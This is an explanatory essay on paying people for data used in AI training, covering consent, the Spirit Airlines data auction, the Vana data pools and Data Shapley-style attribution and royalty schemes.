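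Photographs raise the same problem on a larger scale. A camera roll may hold pictures of a hundred friends, relatives and strangers. Kled's store page advertises earnings from an entire roll "in minutes", which is too little time to ask them all for consent. Claru, another company that buys such material, makes the uploader solely responsible for getting consent. Its *Content Submission, Likeness Release, and Indemnity Terms* requires valid consent from every identifiable person in a file, and a parent's consent for each child. That consent must be perpetual, irrevocable and transferable.

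In practice, a clause like this protects the company more than the friend in the photograph, because the company can point to the uploader's promise if she complains. The friend gets no notice of the sale, so she can't object unless she finds out that the picture has been used. A company that wanted real consent could ask each person directly or blur every face except the uploader's, but both cost money, and blurring would make many pictures less valuable.

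Verb excludes text messages, which removes the most obvious way for its users to sell other people's words. The users' social media activity may still reveal who their friends are and what those friends are doing.

### Work emails, which the employer sells

Someone who writes a work email may have even less say than the friend in a photograph, because the employer usually controls the account and can sell its contents without asking. The largest known example is Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier that stopped flying on 2 May 2026. WIRED reported that Google won an auction for the airline's internal data in August with a bid of $10 million, beating the AI data company Mercor.

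The data includes about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) also lists 20.6 million shared documents, a million timesheet records and 175,658 employee records that go back to 1986. The deal also includes passengers' booking and frequent-flyer information, according to Broderick's *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (2026).

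Novaknown calculates that Google is paying about 1.7 cents a message. The money goes first to Spirit's lenders, and executives receive bonuses tied to the sale. The flight attendants, pilots and office workers who wrote the messages get nothing. Dividing the whole $10 million among the people in Spirit's employee records would have given each about $57, so pay was probably not the workers' main concern.

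Critics of the Spirit Airlines data sale were mainly concerned about privacy. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, point out that the sale agreement covered consumers' privacy but not employees'. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the flight attendants' union in court. The union objected to the sale in August, and in October 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to halt it. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*, reports that the lawmakers doubted that removing names and addresses would make the messages anonymous. For example, colleagues would recognise "the captain who broke her wrist in Fort Lauderdale in March" even if an email didn't name her.

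Google then agreed to tighter terms, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). It will not receive health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records or identity documents. After identifying details are removed, an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union will review the data, and Google has promised not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November.

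The workers won these gains without any power to withhold the data, but they relied on a union that could hire lawyers and on a public court process. Workers at most failing companies have neither. Under the agreement, individual employees still could not refuse to be included or claim a share of the price.

Smaller companies now make such sales routinely. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, has handled more than 150 data deals through a service called Asset Hub, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency start-up, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for files and messages from programs such as Slack and Notion. The former chief executive of cielo24, a captioning company, sold 13 years of staff messages, including jokes, according to a *Forbes* report summarised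 in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. In these deals, the founder or chief executive decides for everyone who wrote in the company's chat.

Buyers want the archives because they show how people work together on long projects. Surge AI, for example, uses them to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise tasks. Nick Heiner, who leads this work, says in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* that one firm's varied and detailed Slack conversations can be more valuable than another firm's chat, email and calendar records combined. The price therefore depends heavily on what the staff wrote. No company has published tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives, so even the buyers may not know what the archives are worth.

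Occasionally a buyer approaches the worker instead. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a "data procurement worker" contacts a journalist. A journalist could refuse or ask for payment, but the notes also contain the words of sources, who spoke to a reporter, not an AI company.

Lawmakers in Washington state have proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would ban employers from selling workplace records, even with identifying details removed, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. Mary Fosse, the bill's sponsor, complained that current state law lets employers treat workers' messages like "scrap metal". The bill would make the Spirit deal illegal even in its final form.

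### Do low prices mean that people do not care?

Thousands of people were willing to sell their private conversations for fifteen cents a minute, which is a low price. Economists have studied what such choices reveal. In one of the best-known experiments, published as *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein offered shoppers at a mall a gift card for answering a survey. The $10 card was anonymous, but with the $12 card the researchers would link the shopper's name to her purchases.

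Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could exchange it for the $12 one, while others started with the $12 card and could make the reverse exchange. Both groups faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity, but 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card switched. If shoppers placed a fixed value on privacy, the two groups should have made similar choices. Among shoppers who picked a card without first holding either, 42% chose the anonymous one when it was listed first and 27% when it was listed second.

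People therefore ask much more to give up privacy than they will pay to get it. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found a larger gap in a survey of Americans, *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but demand $80 a month to allow access to it. Verb's original $50 falls between these figures. The payments in the survey were hypothetical, though, and people may demand less when the money is real.

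Neon's marketing fits this pattern closely. The company argued that companies already know everything about people, who might as well get paid for it. Someone who believes this is like the shopper with the $12 card, because she thinks she has already lost her privacy and is only deciding whether to take some money. Someone who thought of her phone calls as private would be more like the shopper with the anonymous card, and would probably ask for more.

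In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker studied real disclosures by offering MIT students pizza for their friends' email addresses. They made the offer to a random half of 3,108 undergraduates who had signed up to receive $100 in bitcoin. The offer made students less likely to protect their friends by entering false addresses, even students who had said they cared about privacy.

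The same students had to choose a digital wallet for their bitcoin. They tended to take the first wallet listed, even when another suited their stated privacy preferences better. Reassuring but irrelevant text about encryption made them less careful to avoid surveillance. App companies can easily use both effects, since they decide the order of the options and write the reassurances.

Prices also vary with the kind of data. For *How Much Is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (2022), Jeffrey Prince and Scott Wallsten surveyed people in six countries, asking them to choose between services that paid different amounts and collected different data. On average, people wanted $8.44 a month to share their bank balance, $6.05 to let a company read their text messages, and $1.82 to share their location. These sums are modest, and respondents considered each type of data separately,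 so the surveys give some support to the view that many people would sell their data quite cheaply even if they knew what they were selling.

On that view, a low price shows a weak preference. People say they value privacy because they give up nothing by saying so, and a real offer shows how much they would give up for it. Two friends talking to each other on Neon could each earn $18 an hour, well above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A ban would take away that income to protect something they had decided to sell.

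The opposite reading is that people sell their data cheaply because they are poorly informed or need the money. Neon's users could not have known that strangers would be able to get their calls from its servers, and few of Kled's users are likely to have read the clause that lets the company take back their earnings. There is less evidence that people sell out of need. Kled attracted many users in low-wage countries, where a payment that an American would ignore can matter a great deal. This could mean that poverty pushes people into a bad bargain, or that the bargain is better for them than for Americans.

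The experiments support the second reading in that a small change in the starting position or the wording can greatly change people's choices, but they do not show that people would ask for high prices if they were fully informed. App users are also an unusual group, because anyone who would want $80 a month doesn't install a tracker that pays $50. The prices in these apps therefore mostly reflect the preferences of people who mind selling their data least. A better test would be to tell sellers exactly who had bought their data and for what purpose, then let them return the money and have every copy deleted. If few accepted, the case for weak preferences would be much stronger.

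## Vana: pooling data and owning part of the model

Nobody offered Reddit's users even a low price for their posts. Google's licence was worth $60 million a year, according to one of the three people who spoke to Reuters for *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* (2024). Winn points out in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* that the users who wrote the posts had no part in the discussions.

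No user could have changed this alone. Google would hardly notice if one person deleted her posts, and a separate contract with each user would cost more than the posts are worth. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Platforms avoid these costs because they already control all their users' data. Reddit has since tried to use its position to get more from Google. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* reported early talks on a new agreement, which would also encourage more people to post on Reddit.

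Vana tries to let users bargain as a group. Anna Kazlauskas and Art Abal began it as a class project at MIT. Members export their data from platforms, pool it with other people's and vote on who may use it. Kazlauskas described a pool as "a bit like a labor union for data", according to The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*. Kazlauskas also co-wrote *The Economics of AI Training Data*, and she has a commercial interest in that paper's count of deals that pay creators nothing, because Vana sells an alternative.

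### From export to payment

Vana's *The First Open Protocol for AI Data Sovereignty* (2024) describes the original design. Suppose a woman has posted on Reddit for ten years. Privacy laws in Europe and California give her a right to a copy of her data, so she requests one and receives a file of her posts, comments and messages. Because the right belongs to her, she does not need Reddit's permission to add the file to a pool.

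She then encrypts the file and keeps it on a "personal server", which only her key can unlock. The file never goes onto Vana's blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The blockchain records only that she holds the data, who may use it and on what conditions, how the data did in quality checks, and how many tokens she owns.

Next, a group of computers called the Satya Network checks the file inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip whose contents the computer's owner cannot see. The computers publish a signed statement of the result. Some pools also use cryptographic proofs that data came from a particular website or email account.

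Each pool has its own formula for scoring contributions. The formula for a pool of social media data might give weight to an account's age and how much other people respond to its posts, while one for health data might favor recent, frequent measurements from accurate devices. Members receive the pool's tokens according to their scores, and the tokens give them votes and a claim on the pool's income.

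A buyer then makes the pool an offer, which token holders vote on. In Vana's example, a researcher first checks the quality of 10% of the dataset, and trains on the rest only if it is good enough. This eases Arrow's paradox, because the checking and training take place inside the sealed hardware and the researcher never takes a copy away.

Data buyers pay members indirectly. The buyer uses VANA, the network's own currency, to buy some of the pool's tokens on the market, and then destroys ("burns") them. If a thousand members hold 100 tokens each and a buyer burns 10,000 tokens bought at $1 apiece, the $10,000 goes to whoever sold those tokens. A member who kept all of hers receives no cash, but her share of the pool's tokens rises from 0.100% to 0.111%. The larger share is worth something only if another data buyer or a speculator wants the tokens later.

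Vana changed much of this in an upgrade completed on 21 September 2026. Each time an app reads a member's data, it now pays a fee in VANA or in a token tied to an ordinary currency. Some of the fees go to "stakers", who lock up VANA to back the operators that carry the data. A member can grant access to particular records for a limited time, and an app can ask for a computed answer, such as how well the member slept last week, without receiving the underlying records. Vana now presents its pools as one use of a general system for moving a person's data between apps.

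Members can also own part of a model. A developer proposes a model, and members who like the idea contribute data in return for shares in it. Winn reports that members then earn a reward each time the model is used, based on how much their data helped to train it. This royalty depends on measuring each person's contribution, which is much harder than measuring the age of an account.

### The Reddit pool

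In 2024, a machine-learning engineer proposed training a model to write Reddit posts, and more than 140,000 people contributed their Reddit data. Winn says the members set the terms for using the model and kept ownership of it. The pool, rDataDAO, also planned to sell its data directly. To encourage members, its white paper cited a $200 million sale of data from Reddit to Google. That is more than three times the annual price Reuters reported for the deal, though rDataDAO may have been counting several years.

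The pool would probably have earned little from its data. Google's licence brought in about 60 cents a user per year, by the earlier estimate, and at that rate 140,000 people's data would bring in $84,000 a year. Members' private messages might sell for more, because Google cannot read them on the public site.

The plan was to fund the model from a different source, a token sale. An undated draft, *Tokenomics*, proposes a billion tokens representing ownership of the "Reddit Data Model" and offers half of them to the public at one cent each. A full sale would raise $5 million, about sixty times the $84,000. The Reddit pool's treasury would get 30% of the tokens, which its members could distribute, sell or burn. Another 25% would go to a company called ORA that would run the sale, 15% to whoever developed the model, 10% to network fees, and 10% to early purchases by the hundred largest holders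 of the pool's existing token, RDAT. The draft says of these early purchases, "We'll hype this up so that $RDAT is pumped." All six allocations add up to 140%, so at least one would have had to shrink.

It is unclear whether the sale took place. In October 2026 Vana's website still invited people to join the Reddit pool and "earn", but listed no sales of the pool's data or payouts to its members.

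### Who has put money in

In June 2025, Vana Foundation's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data* announced that Unwrapped, a pool of Spotify users, had voted to license data to Solo AI, which makes AI-generated music. Gizmodo's *Spotify Would Prefer You Didn’t Sell Your Own Data for Profit* reports that Solo AI paid $55,000 for data on members' favourite artists, and that each person got about $5 in tokens. The pool had more than 18,000 members, so an equal split would have given them about $3 each. A payment of $5 implies roughly 11,000 recipients, close to the number who voted.

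Investors had put $25 million into Vana over three funding rounds by December 2024, in return for 14.26% of all VANA tokens, according to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The $25 million is about 450 times what Solo AI paid.

Vana also creates new tokens and gives them to pools as rewards. At first, the 16 pools with the most VANA staked on them shared a payment every three weeks. Vana's *Q2 Ecosystem Release* (2025) replaced this with rewards based on trading in a pool's tokens, its number of contributors and the fees it earned from data access. If a member sells $20 worth of reward tokens, the money comes from a buyer who may have no interest in her data, so only the access fees show that anyone wanted to use it.

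These rewards also lose value when the price of the VANA token falls. According to *Vana*, an undated, anonymous review on the ratings site Own Your Mind, the token is 95% below its highest price.

Published figures for Vana's size are hard to compare. Binance reported 2 million users in December 2024, Winn reported over 1 million in April 2025, and Vana itself claimed 1.5 million in October 2026. Vana also reports more than 20 million transactions, but it doesn't say how much data buyers have paid in total.

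### What could go wrong with a pool

Google has little reason to buy from the Reddit pool when Reddit can sell everybody's posts in one contract. The pool needs to offer data Reddit lacks or cannot sell, such as private messages or one person's combined Reddit, Spotify and sleep records. Kazlauskas argues that members can combine these records, while the companies that hold them usually cannot. This is probably the best commercial argument for Vana, since linked records are harder to replace than a sample of forum posts.

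However, platforms can make it harder to export data. Spotify told Unwrapped's developers that they had broken its rules, which forbid developers from collecting and selling user data or using Spotify content for AI models. It objected especially to their use of its API, the channel through which outside software requests data. Spotify also said that users may download a copy of their own data and use it as they see fit, so a pool could continue with files that members request themselves. But it would lose people who don't think $5 is worth the effort.

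Members can also leave the pool by revoking permission at any time, and Vana's software is designed not to decrypt data without current permission. But leaving does not remove the influence of a member's posts on a model already trained on them. Because members can leave easily, buyers may also offer less for a dataset that could shrink before they have finished using it.

Scoring is vulnerable because the checks verify the source of data better than its quality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in general, such tools can confirm that a program fetched information from a particular website, but not that the information is correct. Someone could run a real Reddit account for years, fill it with AI-written comments and export the data without altering it. A formula that rewards old, popular accounts would give that data a high score. The rewards for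 whole pools can be manipulated in similar ways, since traders can raise a token's trading volume by selling it back and forth among themselves.

Voting raises a separate problem because members can sell their tokens. A member who sells her tokens loses her vote while her data stays in the pool, and an outsider who buys enough tokens gains influence over other people's records. In April 2025 the Reddit pool approved new voting rules, with 98.9% in favour. But rDataDAO's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration* reports the winning side as 4.72 million tokens rather than a number of people, so a few large holders could have decided the result.

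The new rules were meant to limit the influence of such holders through quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes is the square of their number. One vote costs one token and ten votes cost a hundred, so a holder with a hundred tokens would have only ten times as much influence as someone with one. She could get around this by spreading her tokens over a hundred accounts and voting once from each. The rules forbid transfers of the special voting tokens, but she could divide her ordinary RDAT among the accounts before exchanging it for voting tokens. The pool can also cancel the votes of delegates it blacklists, which may stop cheats but also gives the majority a way to exclude its critics.

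Even a fair vote can lead to the sale of data from people who object. Assuming everyone's vote counted equally, about fifty people voted against the Spotify deal and nearly 8,000 members did not vote. Members who object can withdraw their data before the sale if they hear about it in time. People who privately messaged a Reddit user who contributes data to the pool have no vote and may not know that the pool exists.

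Wagh and colleagues' design lets each person refuse a request that the majority accepts. A buyer sends a calculation to everyone who might take part, and each person's software accepts or declines it according to rules that person has set. The rules might require the person's approval for every request, or at least a hundred other participants. The calculation runs on each participant's device, and the buyer sees only the combined result. This protects objectors but weakens the group's bargaining power, because the buyer can proceed with whoever accepts.

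### Does any of this need a blockchain?

Allen and colleagues surveyed Vana and other data and model markets that run on blockchains. They found that these markets use cryptocurrency for payments, but that "it remains unclear how else decentralization concretely affects these products". In most, either the designers or the sellers set prices, as already happens in ordinary online marketplaces. Central pricing sometimes works better, as in one car-rental marketplace where owners earned more and customers paid less after the company took over pricing.

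Vana argues that pooling data used to require an intermediary company, which would end up controlling the data and keeping the profits. On Vana, anyone can start a pool, the same published rules apply to every contribution, and members keep their own keys. Allen and colleagues accept part of this argument in principle, because a platform that hands decisions to public rules can bind itself to promises that a company could otherwise break whenever that became profitable.

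That argument depends on the rules staying stable. Vana replaced its reward formula within four months of publishing the design and changed its fees again in 2026. Own Your Mind adds that only approved operators can validate the network and that the Vana Foundation controls its treasury. A member therefore still has to trust the people who run Vana, much as she would have to trust a company. A company could also offer encrypted storage and sealed hardware, and pay her in dollars.

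Cooperatives have pooled data without tokens. MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store medical records and decide study by study whether researchers may use them. In one project, thousands of people recorded their hay fever symptoms for a study of pollen allergies. Each member has one vote and cannot buy more. MIDATA does not pay people for data and puts any surplus back into its services and research. People therefore can't earn an income from their records, but they also have less reason to submit fake data.

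## Data Shapley: dividing revenue by what each contributor's data adds

Vana promises a model's part-owners royalties based on how much each person's data helped to train it. Nobody can look this up in the finished model, because everyone's data changes the same weights. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

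Suppose a company trains a model on data from two people, Ada and Cleo. Ada's data alone would earn $60, Cleo's alone $30, and both together $90. A contributor's Shapley value is the extra revenue her data brings when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Ada adds $60 whether she joins first or second, so she gets $60 and Cleo gets $30.

Ben then arrives with a copy of Ada's data. Three people can join in six orders. Ada comes before Ben in three of them and adds $60, but in the other three she adds nothing, because the company already has the same data from Ben. Her average is $30, and so is Ben's. Cleo still gets $30. In general:

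payment to i = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of people in group S, and v(S) is what a model trained on that group's data would earn. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Ada adds $60 if nobody comes before her (1/3 of orders) or if only Cleo does (1/6), so her share is again $30.

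A simpler rule, leave-one-out, would pay each person the revenue that the company would lose without her data. Ada and Ben would then get nothing, since the company could drop either of them without losing revenue, though it would lose $60 by dropping both. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. Someone whose data never changes the result gets nothing, and two people whose data always has the same effect get the same payment. If revenue comes from two sources, each person's payment is the sum of what she would get from each source. The payments add up to the total revenue.

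Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to machine learning and called the result Data Shapley. They replaced revenue with a model's score on a test. The value of a patient's record therefore depends on the test, the training method and everyone else's records.

In one experiment, researchers used Data Shapley to value the records of 1,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, for predicting cancer. Predictions quickly got worse when the most valuable records were removed first, and improved when the least valuable were removed first. The researchers also valued each health centre's records as a group. Nottingham's had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, perhaps because age, the best predictor overall, did not distinguish the patients there who developed it. If revenue were divided according to these values, Nottingham's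 patients would owe money even though their records were accurate.

### The cost of an exact answer

Calculating Data Shapley values exactly requires a separate model for every possible group of contributors. That means 8 models for three contributors, about a billion for thirty, and a 302-digit number for 1,000.

Ghorbani and Zou therefore used a random sample of orders. They added records one by one, retrained the model each time, and stopped early once new records barely changed the score. In *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar proved that, for a given accuracy, the number of sampled orders needs to grow only in proportion to the number of sellers. The method is practical for small statistical models, but even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, takes about four days to train on one A100 chip. Sampling a hundred orders of a hundred contributors would mean training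 10,000 such models, which would take that chip about 110 years.

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example were missing, without retraining the model. They use the finished model's gradients and curvature (how its error responds to small changes in the weights). Because they estimate the leave-one-out value, they also assign little value to examples that have copies in the data. The estimates are often noisy because one example among millions has very little effect.

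### Keeping score during a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a cheaper method, which assigns credit while the model trains. Training consists of many small steps, each of which uses a batch of texts. For each text there is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. The developer also chooses a validation set, texts that represent what the model should be good at, and computes a gradient for those. At each step, a training text's credit is approximately:

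credit = learning rate × (text's gradient · validation gradient)

The learning rate sets the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A text with gradient (3, −1) gets a credit of 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05, because learning from it also reduces the error on the validation set. A text with gradient (−1, −1) gets −0.03. A text's final score is the sum of its credits over all steps.

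A more exact version of the formula gives a text less credit when others in its batch have similar gradients, so copies share the credit. The faster version above lacks this correction, so two copies in the same batch each get full credit.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions by training GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of texts. The faster version took almost no extra time and estimated the effect of a training step with an error of under 10%. The more exact version roughly doubled the training time and had an error of under 4%. About 16% of the texts had negative scores, although the creators of the Pile had already filtered it. After Wang and colleagues removed these texts, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same error.

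Wang and colleagues also checked whether the scores could trace a text's influence when the wording had changed. They had GPT-4 write new versions of a training text and used these as the validation set. Among about 320,000 training texts, the original ranked first for a light paraphrase, around 32nd for a heavy one, and around 142nd for a new text on a similar topic. For the new text, a search based on shared words ranked the original about 20,900th. They conclude that some owners deserve royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work. Such royalties would go well beyond current copyright law, which protects an author's wording but not her topic. A high rank also doesn't guarantee a large payment, because the credit may be divided among thousands of texts.

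The formula assumes that the developer trains with plain gradient descent, but most developers use a method called Adam, which adjusts each weight's step according to its past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found that scores from separate runs with the two methods had a correlation of only about 0.11. Within a single Adam run, scores from the old formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the true effects. Their corrected formula raised this to 0.999, with training running at 95% of its normal speed. A contributor's royalty could therefore change because an engineer chose a different training method, even if all the data stayed the same.

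The models in these experiments had at most 124 million weights, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama-2-7B. The speed results may well carry over to larger models, but nobody has shown that the scores would be accurate enough to base payments on.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that scoring during training also requires the validation set to exist before training starts. A developer could avoid this by saving copies of the model during training and using them to score the data later. Either way, whoever chooses the validation set largely decides who gets paid.

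### Royalties for each image or text

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using Shapley values to pay copyright owners each time a model produces something. They measure how much more likely the model is to produce a given image when its training data includes an owner's work, and take the logarithm. They then calculate Shapley values from these numbers and convert them into percentages.

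Suppose a user pays $1 for a picture. Adding one painter's work to a training set of public-domain art makes the model 8 times as likely to produce that picture, adding another's makes it twice as likely, and adding both makes it 16 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these factors are 3, 1 and 4, so the first painter gets 75% of the artists' share of the dollar and the second gets 25%.

In tests with Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, the painter whose style the picture resembled received the largest share. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on data from five imaginary owners. For a medical abstract, the owner of similar abstracts had the highest value. The owner of the European Parliament's proceedings had a negative value, which the scheme would treat as zero.

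Wang and colleagues also asked a model trained on the logos of four other brands to generate logos for Coca-Cola and DHL. The four owners received nearly equal shares, which they count as a success because no owner was unduly favoured. But the result also shows a flaw in using percentages, which always add up to 100% even when none of the owners contributed much. Under this method, the four companies would split all the royalties for a Coca-Cola logo, and Coca-Cola would receive none.

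The proposal suits a handful of large owners, such as record companies or publishers. With five owners, the developer needs at most 32 versions of the model and can calculate shares for only a sample of outputs. A person with a few hundred posts would receive a tiny share that might depend more on the randomness of training than on what she wrote.

### When contributions come in stages

The ordinary Shapley value considers every order in which data could be added, including orders that could never happen, such as a copy coming before its original. If a company copies all of Ada's and Cleo's data and sells the result as "augmented" data, the company gets half of the $90. Zheng and colleagues' Asymmetric Data Shapley avoids this by following the order in which the data was produced. It sorts contributions into stages, values each stage with all the earlier ones in place, and uses the ordinary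 Shapley rule only within a stage. The copier gets nothing because its data adds nothing to the originals.

The method can also value services. Suppose Ada's data earns $60, and a firm that corrects its labels raises this to $80. The firm would earn nothing without the data, so the ordinary rule splits the $20 improvement equally between them. The asymmetric rule gives the firm all $20. It also handles training in rounds. Suppose one person's data adds 5 points to a model's score in the first round, and another person's identical data adds 1 point in the second. The asymmetric rule credits them with 5 and 1. The ordinary rule would credit each with 3, if the later data would also have added 5 points on its own.

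Following the order of production can also be unfair. If Ada supplies photographs that are worthless until someone labels them, the asymmetric rule gives all the money to the labeller. The ordinary rule would split it equally, which seems closer to what each of them could demand in a negotiation. The asymmetric rule also depends on honest records of who came first. If Ada and Ben both claim to have written a text, one of them could gain $60 by forging the date.

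### Charging for accuracy

All these rules divide revenue that somebody has already collected. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar designed a marketplace that also decides what buyers pay. A buyer, such as a delivery company that wants to forecast demand, bids what each additional point of accuracy is worth to it. The marketplace trains a model on the sellers' data, gives the buyer only the model's predictions, and charges according to how much the forecast improves. If the buyer bids less than the current price, the marketplace adds noise to the data to make the predictions worse.

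The payment formula gives buyers a reason to bid honestly. Suppose the price is $1,000 a point, the full data would improve the forecast by 10 points, and buyers who bid less than the price get a proportionally smaller improvement. A buyer who bids b dollars then pays b²/200 dollars. A company that values a point at $600 and bids $600 gets 6 points, worth $3,600 to it, and pays $1,800, so it gains $1,800. If it bids $400, it gains only $1,600. If it bids $1,000, it gets all 10 points, worth $6,000 to it, but pays $5,000, so it gains only $1,000.

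In model-based pricing, a seller offers better and worse versions of a model at different prices. Zheng and colleagues note that many such schemes aim for "arbitrage-free" prices, meaning buyers can't save money by combining cheap versions. For example, if a seller makes a cheap version by adding random noise, averaging four separately made versions cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. If the cheap version costs $10, the seller can charge at most $40 for a version with a quarter of the variance.

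### Copies and false names

Ada can increase her share by registering a second copy of her data under another name. The three identical copies, including Ben's, would each earn $20, so her total would rise from $30 to $40. With nine accounts, she would get $54 and Ben would get $6.

Agarwal and colleagues discourage this by reducing a seller's payment for every similar dataset on the market. With the setting they use in their proof, each identical copy halves the payment to all the others. If Cleo's data has nothing in common with Ada's, the two rules give these results:

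| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, Ben has a copy | $30 | $30 | $30 | $90 |
| Shapley, Ada adds a second account | $40 | $20 | $30 | $90 |
| With the similarity penalty, Ben has a copy | $15 | $15 | $30 | $60 |
| With the similarity penalty, Ada adds a second account | $10 | $5 | $30 | $45 |

The second account now costs Ada $5, but it costs Ben $10, so she might still open one to drive him out of the market. The penalty also hurts honest people whose data happens to be similar, as much personal data is. Some of the revenue never reaches the sellers, so a marketplace that keeps the difference has a reason to exaggerate how similar their data is.

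Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and prevent sellers from gaining by copying their data. For example, a marketplace that earns $60 from three identical datasets cannot tell whether they come from three people or two. If it must pay out the full $60 and treat identical data equally, each copy gets $20, and a seller who submits copies from two accounts gets $40.

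*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes grouping similar data and calculating Shapley values for the groups. Ada's and Ben's copies would then form one group that receives $60 however many accounts they open. In tests on artificial data, contributors who made copies or near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary rule, but 0.96 times under the grouped one. The marketplace still has to divide the $60 within the group, and if it does so by account, Ada again receives $40.

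A contributor can also gain by splitting her data without copying anything. Suppose Ada has English sentences and Ben has their French translations, and the two sets are worth $90 together but nothing apart. Ada and Ben each get $45. If Ada divides her sentences between two accounts and the model needs all of them, there are three essential accounts that get $30 each, so she receives $60. A search for similar data would not detect the split, because her two halves have nothing in common. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes a rule under which dividing a fixed dataset among "shell companies" brings no gain, but copying changes the dataset, so a marketplace would need a separate defence against copying.

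Charging a fee for each account limits the damage. A third account would earn Ada another $7.50 and a fourth another $4.50, so with a $5 fee she would stop at three. Identity checks like Kled's have a similar effect.

### Paying people to be honest when nobody knows the answer

Some data has no test score. For example, a company that buys recordings of phone calls might pay people to judge which ones are staged, without knowing the answer itself. If it pays them for agreeing with each other, they can all get paid by calling every recording genuine.

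A method called peer prediction corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. Suppose half the recordings are staged, and two raters each judge correctly 80% of the time. The company pays a rater $1 if both give the same answer about one recording, and deducts $1 if her answer about a second recording matches her partner's answer about a third. Honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same recording and 50% of the time on different recordings, so each earns 18 cents on average. If both always answer "genuine", their answers always match, so the deduction cancels the payment and they earn nothing. If one reports the opposite of what she believes while the other is honest, she loses 18 cents on average.

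The method fails if raters agree on a trick beforehand. For example, they could call a recording genuine whenever its length is an even number of seconds. Their answers would then always match on the same recording but only half the time on different ones, and they would earn 50 cents each without listening.

Peer prediction also needs at least two people with information about the same thing. Friends might confirm where a diarist was last Tuesday, but nobody else can verify whether she has described her feelings honestly. For the most personal data, a buyer has to rely on the seller's reputation, on consistency with other records, or on giving the seller no reason to lie.

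### Data made for the test

Paying contributors by test score gives them a reason to supply whatever raises the score. If a contributor learns the questions in a medical test, she can submit reworded versions with the answers, which would raise the model's score without making it any more useful to doctors. In an experiment by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, a training text ranked first among 320,000 when the validation set was a light paraphrase of it. This suggests that someone who submitted a light paraphrase of the validation set could expect a similar rank.

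Keeping the test secret helps, but a contributor who makes many submissions can learn about the questions from her payments. A developer could also change the questions regularly or, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for their marketplace, pay according to how well a model predicts events that have not happened yet. Paying for accurate predictions works for demand forecasts, where the outcome soon becomes known, but is much harder to apply to a model meant to write well or sound like a particular person.

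Even a test chosen in good faith measures the value of data only for the tasks it covers. The parliamentary proceedings had a negative value for a medical abstract, but they might be very valuable for translation. If a company bases payments on a narrow test, contributors will eventually supply a narrow range of data.

### How much to share, and what originality is worth

In the royalty proposal, the developer chooses how much of the revenue to divide among the contributors. Wang and colleagues also suggest treating the developer as one more contributor, without whom the data earns nothing. If Ada and Cleo supply the data, this gives the developer $45, Ada $30 and Cleo $15.

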